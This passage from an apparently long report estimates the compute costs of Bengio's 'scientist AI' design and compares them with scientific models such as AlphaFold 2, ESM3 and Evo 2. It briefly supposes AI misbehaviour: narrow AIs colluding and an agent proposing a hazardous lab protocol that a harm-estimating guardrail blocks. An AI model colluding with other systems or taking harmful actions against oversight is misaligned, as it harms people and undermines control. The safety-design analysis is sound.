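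The paper does describe how the Predictor should learn about claims whose truth nobody recorded. Whenever the data contain a claim, the Explainer has to include the truth of that claim among its hypotheses. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bridge is closed. With invented numbers, the Predictor might give a 10% chance that the bridge is closed, a 50% chance of such a report if it is, and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. The probability of the report is then

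0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0545,

and the probability that the bridge is closed, given the report, is 0.05/0.0545, or about 92%. If the newspaper were just as likely to print the story when the bridge was open, the probability would stay at 10%. By adjusting these numbers to explain many reports, the Predictor learns both about bridges and about newspapers.

This takes three probability estimates, whereas a language model would make one pass over the sentence. If each estimate needed its own pass, training on claims would take about three times as much compute. The problem grows with the number of hypotheses. Ten true-or-false statements have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and training can only sample a few of them.

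The safety argument also requires a set share of training to go to questions about harm, and it requires the Predictor to practice questions about the effects of its own answers, such as how a market would move if it released a certain price forecast. If these two kinds of question took up a tenth of training, the run would have to be about 11% longer to include the same amount of other training.

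### Rewriting the training text

Before any of this, LawZero has to contextualize the text. DeepSeek V3's training run is a convenient yardstick, with 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters. If a model of V3's size did the rewriting, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, reading everything once would take

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Writing takes about the same compute per token, so producing a new version of equal length would require the same amount again. The total is two-thirds of the compute used in V3's main training stage, or about US$3.6 million at V3's cost per operation.

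The actual cost would probably be higher, because chips perform fewer operations per second when a model generates text than when it is trained. The model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory for each one. If chips were a third as efficient at generating text as in training, contextualization would cost about US$7 million, compared with US$5.3 million for the training stage.

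A smaller model would need much less compute for the rewriting, because compute is proportional to the number of active parameters. With 3 billion instead of 37 billion, rewriting would take about 5% as much compute as the training stage. Ordinary code could also take the author, site and date from each web page and label the text as a claim, which is the default in LawZero's design. The model would then only have to mark exceptions, such as measurements, instead of copying out every sentence. If it wrote one token for every ten it read, the 3-billion-parameter model would need about 3% of the training compute.

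Labeling uncertain cases as claims by default makes a small model less risky. If the model labels a real measurement as a claim, the Predictor loses a little information, but if it labels a rumor as a fact, the Predictor learns something false. With this default, most errors would be of the first, less harmful kind. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference.

Labels alone may not be enough, though. A sentence like "He denied it" contains a claim, but the Explainer can't evaluate whether it is true until the text specifies who denied what. Working that out across trillions of tokens requires a system that can read reasonably well. The added details also lengthen the text, and if the text became 20% longer, each training run on it would cost 20% more.

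For small experiments, contextualization could take more compute than training. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. Having a model of V3's size rewrite that text would take 1.5 × 10²³, two and a half times as much. At V3's cost per operation, the rewriting would cost only about US$240,000, and LawZero could use the text again in later experiments. But it would have to redo the rewriting each time it changed the procedure, and the early experiments are meant to find the right procedure.

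### Learning from whole statements

A language model gets a training signal from every token, while a Predictor that judges whole statements gets fewer, larger signals. Suppose a 4,000-token document contains 200 statements of 20 tokens each. A language model makes 4,000 predictions in a single pass through it. If the Predictor judged each statement in a separate pass, with all the earlier text as context, it would make 200 judgments, a twentieth as many, and process about 400,000 tokens, which takes about 100 times the compute.

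LawZero can avoid most of that extra compute with a network that reads the document once and gives a probability at the end of each statement. The compute then falls to a language model's level, but the network still gets only 200 training signals instead of 4,000. How much this matters is unclear, because the network may learn more from judging a full statement than from predicting the word "of".

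Every record in the data is a true statement, if only in the sense that somebody said the words, so a Predictor that answered 100% to everything would fit the records perfectly. Training has to rule this out, perhaps by including false alternatives or by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1. Bengio says that training will reward this kind of coherence. Each extra statement the Predictor has to judge adds to the cost.

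The cheapest solution may be to keep word-by-word training for things people said. The probability that someone wrote a sentence of m words is the product

P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁),

so the Predictor could get a lesson from every word, as a language model does. Bengio describes the new objective as close to that of pretraining, which suggests he has something like this in mind. The danger is that the Predictor would learn to imitate people after all and ignore the hypotheses that are supposed to explain what they say. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will win out as explanations, because one fact can account for many different people's statements. They list this as an assumption to test.

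### Training the Explainer

The Explainer has to find a few useful hypotheses among more than anyone could list. Bayes's rule gives each hypothesis z a weight,

R(z) = P(z) × P(data | z),

and its posterior probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all hypotheses. Older methods search for heavily weighted hypotheses afresh for each question. Amortized inference instead trains a network to propose them, so that the cost of the search falls mostly on training and each later question is cheap. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a model of this kind.

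They do not say how to train it. Dung and Mai mention one candidate, the generative flow network, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. It builds an object step by step, such as a hypothesis word by word, and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its weight. For text written from left to right, a common version of the training objective is

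loss = [log Z + log q(z) − log R(z)]²,

where q(z) is the network's probability of writing z and Z is its running estimate of the total weight. If the loss is zero for every hypothesis, then q(z) = R(z)/Z, which is the posterior.

For example, if three hypotheses have weights of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained network proposes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that only maximized the weight would end up proposing the first every time. A guardrail needs the other two as well, because the 10% hypothesis may be the one in which an action does harm.

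The first experiments were small by the standards of language models. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues had a network assemble molecules from up to eight building blocks, and it found a wider variety of promising molecules than rival methods. In *Bayesian structure learning with generative flow networks* (2022), which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues cite as an early implementation, Deleu and colleagues sampled diagrams of cause and effect among at most tens of variables. But a Predictor has to handle any statement someone can write in English.

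Later work applied the idea to language models. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu et al., 2024) used models of up to about 6 billion parameters and treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden variable to sample. Its method had the clearest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when labeled examples were few. *FlowRL* (Zhu et al., 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to match a distribution of rewards. That model scored better in mathematics than one trained with the group-comparison method DeepSeek used for R1. Both studies started from already trained language models, so they offer little evidence about the cost of training from random weights.

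Several known difficulties could raise that cost. The loss corrects only the hypotheses that the network generates, so training may never discover a good one to which the network assigns a very low probability. A long hypothesis gets a single score, which gives little indication of which words made it good or bad. In scientist AI, the weights would also come from the Predictor, which is still learning, so the Explainer's training target would keep changing.

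### The price of an answer

Averaging over hypotheses takes more compute per answer. Suppose a question is 500 tokens long. To answer it directly, the Predictor reads those 500 tokens. If the Explainer first writes 16 sets of hypotheses, each 200 tokens long, and the Predictor then reads them, the two process about 6,900 tokens, or 14 times as many.

This is only partly a disadvantage compared with language models, since R1 and its successors also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek's compressed memory would help here too, because all 16 sets can share one stored copy of the question. But the typical error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many.

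Rare dangers are a bigger problem. If the hypothesis that a script deletes a company's backups turns up in 1% of the Explainer's sets, 16 sets will miss it 85% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 300 sets. A better Explainer would avoid most of these extra sets by always including the hypothesis, even when it is unlikely. The Predictor could then give it a probability of 1% and weigh both cases, as in the earlier example about rain in Montreal. The amount LawZero spends on training the Explainer therefore affects the cost of every later answer.

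A guardrail must make at least two harm estimates for each proposed action, one for allowing it and one for blocking it. LawZero could reduce the cost by using direct answers for routine actions and calling the Explainer only for doubtful ones, since the design permits both.

### Which reinforcement learning is still allowed

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he once showed reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". The 2026 paper takes a more careful position. It bans rewarding a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether actual or predicted. This rules out training on users' approval, rewarding the Predictor for completing tasks in a live environment, and choosing among versions of a Predictor by how accurate their forecasts turned out to be after release. *The Scientist AI* also rules out objectives based on the Predictor's forecast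 of its own future performance.

The Predictor can still learn from experience in other ways. Bengio says it can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, as it does from other data. LawZero can also record the effects of a released Predictor and add them to the dataset for the next training run. The Predictor can query databases and run code if that improves its answer to the current question. LawZero may train a component to choose these tools, provided that the component is scored on lowering J and not on some effect on the world.

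Fornasiere and colleagues hold the Explainer, which they call the generator, to a less strict safety standard than the Predictor, which judges everything the Explainer proposes. That seems to allow training similar to R1's. Suppose the Explainer writes 16 proof sketches for each of many conjectures that mathematicians have already proved or refuted. Some sketches will move the Predictor's probability towards the known answer, and training could make the Explainer more likely to write sketches like those. Without the refuted conjectures, training would also favor sketches that make any conjecture look true. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the training signal depends only on fixed data, so it appears to satisfy their rule.

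If that is right, scientist AI could keep much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, but would lose more of the progress in training agents. Records of other agents are only a partial substitute, because they don't show what would have happened after an action that no agent tried. R1-Zero learned from its own new attempts at every step, whereas a released Predictor couldn't learn from its mistakes until the next training run. The best records also belong to the companies that run the most agents, which have little reason to share them.

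### Which savings carry over

The table sorts the main sources of cheaper training by how likely they are to help with a Predictor.

| Source of savings | Prospects for a Predictor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster chips | Good | The arithmetic is the same |
| 8-bit number formats | Good, after testing | Rounding errors could distort very small probabilities of harm |
| Attention kernels, which are programs that reduce memory traffic when a transformer looks back at earlier words | Good | They work for any transformer |
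| Mixture of experts | Fairly good | The objective doesn't restrict the network's design |
| Rules for dividing compute between model size and text | Unknown | Researchers measured them for next-word prediction |
| Better selection of training text | Partial | Developers choose text that improves language models, and contextualization may change which text is useful |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | Poor | The answers would count only as claims that the model made |
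| Reinforcement learning | Mixed | Checkable answers may be usable, but rewards for real-world results are not |

The entry for training text is important because Patel and Han found that better text saved more compute than better model recipes. Some of that gain should carry over, because a clear textbook is more informative than spam whether the network predicts words or judges claims. But a dubious web page does less harm when the Predictor treats it as a record of what someone said, so careful filtering may help less.

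The restrictions on reinforcement learning also make 3× a year the safer estimate of progress, because the higher estimates include gains from later training that scientist AI may not be able to use.

At that rate, if a Predictor took five times as much compute to train as an equally capable language model, LawZero's 4.2-year wait to match today's leader would grow by ln 5/ln 3, or about 1.5 years. This delay would stay the same however long the program ran. Slower progress would add a longer delay. If only half of each year's gain carried over on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, and the wait would double to 8.4 years.

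LawZero could find out fairly cheaply which of these cases it faces. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly US$160,000 at V3's cost per operation. LawZero could train a Predictor and an ordinary language model at that scale, then repeat the comparison with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute. The eight runs would cost about US$360,000 if the two methods were equally expensive, or about US$1.1 million if the Predictor cost five times as much, excluding salaries, failed attempts and contextualization. The comparison needs several sizes because the Predictor's extra cost might grow or shrink with scale, as the transformer's advantage over older networks did. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, LawZero is already testing each component at increasing scales.

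## How much compute have scientific AI models needed?

Training a leading scientific model has cost between tens of thousands and a few million US dollars. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly US$34,000 in chip rental. The largest known training run of a language model took more than 100,000 times as much compute. LawZero could therefore easily afford the final training run for a scientific model. It would have more trouble paying for the work before that run, especially the laboratory measurements that the model learns from.

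### AlphaFold 2's training run

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids and predicts where each atom ends up. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report that they used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, an AI chip with two cores. The main stage took about a week and a further stage, on longer stretches of protein, about four days:

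128 cores × 11 days × 24 hours = 33,792 core-hours,

or about 1.2 × 10⁸ core-seconds.

To turn this into FLOP, assume that the run used 16-bit arithmetic, in which each core can do about 6.15 × 10¹³ operations a second. Chips don't sustain their top speed, and Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. At 40%, the total is

(1.2 × 10⁸) × (6.15 × 10¹³) × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

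At an assumed rent of US$1 per core-hour, the run cost about US$34,000.

The 40% is the weakest of these assumptions. *FastFold* (2022) describes a faster way to train AlphaFold 2, taking 2.81 days on 256 and later 512 Nvidia A100 chips. In the later stage, the 512 chips together did 6.02 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even at that rate for the whole 2.81 days, they would have done only 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, half the estimate above, so the true figure for AlphaFold 2 is probably lower than 3 × 10²¹. The two estimates still agree within a factor of three, the margin of error Epoch AI allows for the entries it is most confident about. The dollar figure doesn't depend on how fully the chips were used, because the rent is the same.

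Later engineering made the training much faster but not obviously cheaper. *ScaleFold* (2024) reports finishing the main stage in under 10 hours on up to 2,080 H100s, which is up to 20,800 chip-hours, or about US$42,000 at US$2 per chip-hour.

### Scientific models beside language models

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. OpenFold3, an open model of the same type, gives a useful indication of the cost. According to *STORM* (2026), a paper on predicting how tightly drugs bind to proteins, the second preview version of OpenFold3 trained for 14 days on 256 H100s. That is 86,016 chip-hours, or about US$172,000 at US$2 per chip-hour. Scaling this by the amount of training data gives about 33,000 chip-hours for Boltz-2, a similar model, though *STORM* presents that figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

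Protein language models learn from sequences alone, mostly by predicting hidden amino acids. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a 2024 model with 98 billion parameters that took over 10²⁴ FLOP and can design new proteins. By the usual rule, that much compute corresponds to training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. EvolutionaryScale, the company that built the model, lists 771 billion unique tokens, so training used each one about twice. The newer ESMC used less compute. Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf* gives 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version, which has 6 billion parameters.

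The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which models DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes Evo 2 one of the largest scientific models.

An example outside biology is Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead. It trained for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training used about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, within a factor of three of the estimate for AlphaFold 2.

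The table compares these models with language models. Where only a model's FLOP count is known, its cost is that count multiplied by DeepSeek V3's cost per operation. GraphCast's cost is based on an assumed price of US$3 per chip-hour.

| Model | Year | Subject | Basis of the estimate | Training FLOP | Cost of final run | Powers of ten below Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Protein shapes | 128 TPU v3 cores, 11 days | 3 × 10²¹ | US$34,000 | 5.2 |
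| GraphCast | 2023 | Weather | 32 TPU v4 chips, 4 weeks | 8.5 × 10²¹ | US$65,000 | 4.8 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | Protein sequences | Outside estimate | 6 × 10²³ | US$1 million | 2.9 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Protein design | Developer's figure | 1 × 10²⁴ | US$1.6 million | 2.7 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | DNA | Parameters and tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | US$3.6 million | 2.4 |
| OpenFold3, preview 2 | 2025 | Molecular complexes | 256 H100s, 14 days | 1.2 × 10²³ | US$172,000 | 3.6 |
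| ESMC 6B | 2026 | Protein sequences | Developer's figure | 2.4 × 10²³ | US$380,000 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4, larger model | 2026 | General | Parameters and tokens | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | US$15 million | 1.7 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | General | Outside estimate | over 10²⁶ | over US$160 million | 0.7 or less |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | General | Outside estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | US$810 million | 0 |

The costs based on V3 are probably too low, because DeepSeek was unusually efficient. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) puts the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in the high millions of dollars, several times the figure calculated from V3's rate. Even at that price, LawZero could pay for a run the size of ESM3's with its Canadian and German funding.

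xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10²⁶ FLOP in training. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, but the leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so newer models may well have used more. If training compute at the frontier kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and each scientific model would be behind by another factor of ten.

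### Why scientific models are cheap to train

AlphaFold 2 predicts only the positions of atoms and needs no knowledge of law, French or computer code. Its main training stage used about 10 million samples of 256 amino acids each, or 2.6 billion amino acids. DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 6,000 times as many. AlphaFold 2 probably used more compute per amino acid than V3 used per token, so its lower total compute comes from processing far less data.

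AlphaFold 2's designers also built a good deal of biology and geometry into the network. For any three amino acids, the distance from the first to the third can't exceed the sum of the other two distances. The network therefore updates its estimate for each pair of amino acids using the triangles they form with a third. It also compares the protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together over evolution are often close together in the folded shape. A general network would have to learn these patterns from examples. Jumper and colleagues credit this built-in structure with letting the network learn far more efficiently from limited data.

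Limited data also limit how much compute is worth buying, since training longer on the same examples eventually stops helping. Scientists had determined the structures of only about 100,000 unique proteins. But these were laboratory measurements, which a Predictor could treat as facts without the contextualization that ordinary text requires. Jumper and colleagues added to them by having an early version of the model predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences. They then drew 75% of the final model's training examples from those predictions and 25% from measured structures.

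The built-in structure makes training less efficient. In *MegaFold*, La, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied an open version of AlphaFold 3, which has only about 500 million parameters. Each training step launched over 100 times as many small computations as a step for a language model of similar size. The AI chips also had to wait while ordinary processors prepared the data, which took between 2 and 60 seconds per step. Tripling the input length from 64 to 192 units multiplied the memory needed for the most demanding operation by 7.4. The researchers' improvements made training up to 1.73 times faster. A laboratory that used the usual rule for language models to budget for such a model would set its budget much too low.

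### Costs outside the final run

The US$34,000 figure for AlphaFold 2 covers one training run. Jumper and colleagues trained five versions with different random starting points, plus an early model that generated extra data. If all six had needed a full run, they would have cost about US$200,000, excluding failed experiments. The paper has 34 authors. At an illustrative US$200,000 each, one year of their time would cost US$6.8 million, or 200 times as much as the single run.

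OpenFold3 gives some idea of how much computing a project needs beyond its final training run. SandboxAQ, a company that helped build it, advertises 5 million GPU-hours "beyond model training" and 40 million CPU-hours to generate data. At US$2 an hour, the GPU time alone would cost US$10 million, 58 times the cost of the 86,016 GPU-hours that trained the second preview. This ratio is rough, because the 5 million hours is a promotional figure and the company doesn't explain what the hours were for. If it is close, the final run took under 2% of the project's GPU time. OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax used between 10% and 23% of their research compute on final runs, so a narrow model's final run may be an even worse guide to its developer's total costs than a general model's.

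Laboratory work costs far more than the computing. Determining a protein structure takes months to years, according to Jumper and colleagues. If each of the 100,000 structures took one person-year at an illustrative US$100,000, the collection would have cost US$10 billion. Google DeepMind could download it free from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have filled over decades. GraphCast similarly relied on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather data, which governments had paid to collect and process.

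LawZero could make the same savings in fields where someone has already made and shared the measurements. In other fields, it would have to pay for laboratory work, or wait for others to do it, before compute became the main problem.

### How fast biological models have grown

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that compute for models of protein and DNA sequences had increased 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. It estimated the compute for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model from 2023, at about 6 × 10²³ operations. Using a larger dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) that growth had slowed after 2021.

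Epoch AI then fitted separate trends to the models that used the most compute. The compute used by protein language models has grown 3.7-fold a year since May 2021, with a range from 2.0 to 6.0. Specialized models such as AlphaFold use about a tenth as much, and their compute has grown 2.2-fold a year since May 2022, with a range from 1.1 to 7.4. If the compute used by frontier language models keeps growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and both groups will widen.

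The slowdown is less certain than these figures suggest. Each trend rests on fewer than 20 models, and the statistical comparison that favors a slowdown doesn't rule out steady growth. The growth rate also depends on which models are included. When Epoch AI used the ten largest specialized models at each date instead of the four largest, the rate rose to 4.3-fold, with a range from 0.3-fold, which would be a steep decline, to 22-fold.

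Lack of money doesn't seem to be holding these models back. Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does. Many developers also avoid most of the training cost by starting from someone else's model. Of 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, 253 build on an existing one, and 58 of those use ESM-2, an earlier model in the same family as ESM3.

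### Whether larger models predict better

As ESM-2's developers made it larger, each increase in size helped less, probably because the model had run short of new data. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that ESMC continued to improve up to 6 billion parameters. ESMC's developers had raised the number of training sequences from about 50 million to 2.8 billion, mostly by adding genetic material from soil, seawater and animal guts.

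ESMC's accuracy at predicting which amino acids touch each other rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. That is roughly

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b, for ten times the money. The three released sizes of ESMC differ in training compute by a factor of only 19, which is a short range from which to predict what a much larger model would do.

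Larger models have also done better at protein design. Biohub reports that, across versions of ESM3 from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters, the larger ones solved harder design problems. These problems required placing amino acids that are far apart in the chain close together in the folded protein. Further training on feedback about the model's own designs made the larger versions' advantage clearer.

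The extra compute improves results less than one might expect on harder prediction tasks. Neurohive reports that ESMFold2, which adds a structure predictor to ESMC, had a 50% success rate (±2 points) at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, compared with 47% (±2 points) for AlphaFold 3. ESMFold2 used the sequence alone, while AlphaFold 3 also used related sequences. With related sequences, ESMFold2 reached 53%.

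Repeated attempts made more difference. When ESMFold2 made 1,000 predictions per case and picked the one it rated highest, its success rate rose from 49% to 65%. Given enough attempts, a version with half as many layers in the structure predictor also reached 65%. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports a similar benefit for antibodies, with accuracy still rising at 1,000 attempts, but no such large gain for other kinds of molecules.

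More data can stop helping as well. AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences, but improved only slightly beyond about 100. When Jumper and colleagues removed one of the two large sequence collections it searched, the average score fell by 0.4 or 0.7 points out of 100, depending on the collection. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Searching the second collection therefore added little on average, though a few proteins lost more than 20 points without it.

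Changes in model size and design have not solved the problem of unfamiliar molecules. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* compared how well AlphaFold 3 and three similar models predict the way small molecules, such as drugs, fit into proteins. All four did better on cases that resembled their training data. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the others, but the models' differences in design and data mattered little.

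Developers may therefore need new kinds of measurements, which are expensive, more than larger training runs. At V3's cost per operation, US$1 million would buy about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the training compute of ESMC 6B. At the illustrative US$100,000 per structure, the same money would add ten proteins to an archive of 100,000.

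## Can a narrow scientific model do what scientist AI is meant to do?

A narrow model can help researchers in one field, which is one of the uses Bengio's group has in mind for scientist AI. It can't act as a guardrail for general agents, because judging whether an action will hurt someone usually takes knowledge from several fields. A general model that calls on narrow ones might do both jobs. The savings for LawZero would depend on how capable the general model has to be.

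### The argument for tool AI

Anthony Aguirre is chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he argues that humanity should not build AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. His chapter *Engineering the future* recommends what he calls Tool AI instead. A program that bids at auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is extremely capable, but only at Go.

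Aguirre thinks such tools could deliver nearly everything people want from AI. The world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and he would rather give them better tools than build artificial colleagues. Many of the most capable systems for scientific prediction are already narrow, and they need little compute compared with language models. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer. But people may not be able to undo a disaster, and they can build more general AI later, once they know how to make it safe.

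Narrowness also limits what an AI could do with a bad goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, so removing any one prevents most ways of losing control. A model trained only on protein data has no information about money, computers or people to use in a plan. Bengio and colleagues think some narrow agents, such as one that operates a drug-discovery robot, might be safe enough to run, but they warn that several narrow AIs could collude.

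In fields with known laws, a laboratory could also use those laws to simulate training examples instead of paying for as many measurements. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, and AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games generated from those rules. Bengio and colleagues expect something similar in physics, where the equations are short but working out what they imply for a large molecule is hard.

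People can also check a narrow model's results, at least in some subjects. In mathematics and programming, a check costs almost nothing. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in medicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. The results of a narrow disease model may therefore be harder to check than a general model's proof.

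A commenter on the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* suggests that, until people know how to control general AIs, they should be rarer among AIs than stem cells are in the body, which has about one for every 150 million specialized cells. Aguirre is less strict and counts general "oracles", which only answer questions, among the useful tools. Scientist AI fits that description, so one can accept his whole argument and still want LawZero to build a general model.

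### What a narrow model leaves out

Scientist AI has to give a probability for any statement in ordinary language, under whatever conditions the user specifies. With a narrow model like AlphaFold 2, a user can't ask whether a misfolded protein causes a disease, or whether a hospital could afford the treatment.

Those conditions are usually incomplete. Bengio and colleagues give the example of estimating the chance of rain when the grass is wet. The answer depends partly on whether someone turned on a sprinkler, which the question doesn't mention, so the system has to generate that possibility itself. A narrow model uses only the kinds of information its designers chose.

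Scientist AI must also propose causes, including ones that nobody has observed, and work out what would happen if those causes were different. Narrow models can do this on a small scale, as Deleu and colleagues showed with their diagrams of cause and effect. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on theories that cover a single domain and are short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

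These limits may be acceptable for scientific work. Most investigations stay within one domain, so Bengio and colleagues think specialized networks might be enough for now, or could at least assist researchers. Robert Worden is generally pessimistic about the safety of neural networks, but in *AI and World Models* (2026) he considers them safe for research in which a competent scientist checks all the outputs. The scientist then supplies the broad knowledge that the model lacks. This arrangement won't work for a guardrail that has to check thousands of actions a day.

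For projects that need more creativity, Bengio and colleagues suggest distilling a narrow model from a powerful general scientist AI. The narrow model would keep some of the general model's ability to handle new situations while knowing only the relevant field. But someone has to build the general model first, so distillation doesn't help a laboratory that can't afford one.

### Judging a laboratory protocol

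Laboratories often add a little sodium azide to antibody solutions to stop bacteria growing in them. Suppose an AI agent running an automated laboratory proposes a protocol that ends by pouring the leftover solution down the sink. The azide can react with copper or lead pipes to form explosive deposits, which may go off when a plumber opens the pipe months later. A protein model could predict whether the antibody will bind to its target, but its prediction would be the same whether or not the protocol was dangerous.

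With invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the drains contain copper or lead, a 20% chance that a dangerous deposit then builds up, and a 5% chance that the deposit injures someone. The probability of harm is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005.

If the guardrail's threshold is 1 in 1,000, it should block the protocol and accept a version that sends the waste to a disposal company. Making this estimate requires some knowledge of chemistry, the likely age of the building, how much solution the laboratory discards and how plumbers work.

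A model trained on laboratory accidents would probably catch this one. But another protocol might be physically harmless and still involve using patients' samples without their consent, or buying up a reagent that a hospital needs for its tests. Recognizing each of these dangers requires knowledge from a different field, so a model that covered them all would no longer be narrow. Worden likewise argues, more generally, that a guardrail's model of the world has to include people and how they behave, because AI affects society as much as the physical world. He would build that model from conventional software, whose properties engineers can prove, rather than a neural network, but he believes Bengio intends the same scope.

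The guardrail also has to interpret its instructions. A rule such as "do not endanger the public" has several reasonable readings, and Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them. They also require the guardrail to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, which no protein model could be if that AI is a general agent.

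Narrow tools may need guardrails themselves. A protein-design model that has no information about what toxins do to people can't detect that it has designed one. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which is less worrying than a pet tiger but not safe in itself. He calls for external guardrails and limits on access.

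### General models on specialist tasks

Even within a single field, narrow models now compete with general ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. One problem concerns fluid flow over a flat plate, and another concerns the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The researchers tested five AI agents on the problems, with and without web search.

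| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without | Average cost per problem with search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | US$2.33 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | US$4.81 |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | US$1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open weights) | 27 | 25 | US$0.75 |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.3 (open weights) | 21 | 26 | US$6.23 |

The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had made several more errors, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. The problems spanned 11 areas of physics, all of which a set of narrow models would have to cover. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

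The test covers only part of the job of scientist AI, which is supposed to propose hypotheses as well as test them. People had already chosen the problems and made them precise. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find uninteresting.

General models have also begun to design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) describes designs that the company's models made by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the main experiment. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to attach to them. For one target, the model first proposed how a small protein might interact with it, then wrote code to look for shapes and amino acids that would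 allow that interaction. Specialized models supplied the final sequences and picked the candidates for testing. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets.

The successes were spread unevenly across targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, attributes 18 of the 35 successful designs to one target and only one to another. Binding is also an early step towards a drug, and further tests would have to show that a protein is stable, safe and biologically active.

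The models did better when they started from a molecule that already worked. They rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. In a similar test on pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 new versions (66%) still bound.

General models can also operate specialized ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI model could run protein-design workflows and reproduce published AI tools for biology. That model also outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four sets of biology questions.

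### Where specialized models still do better

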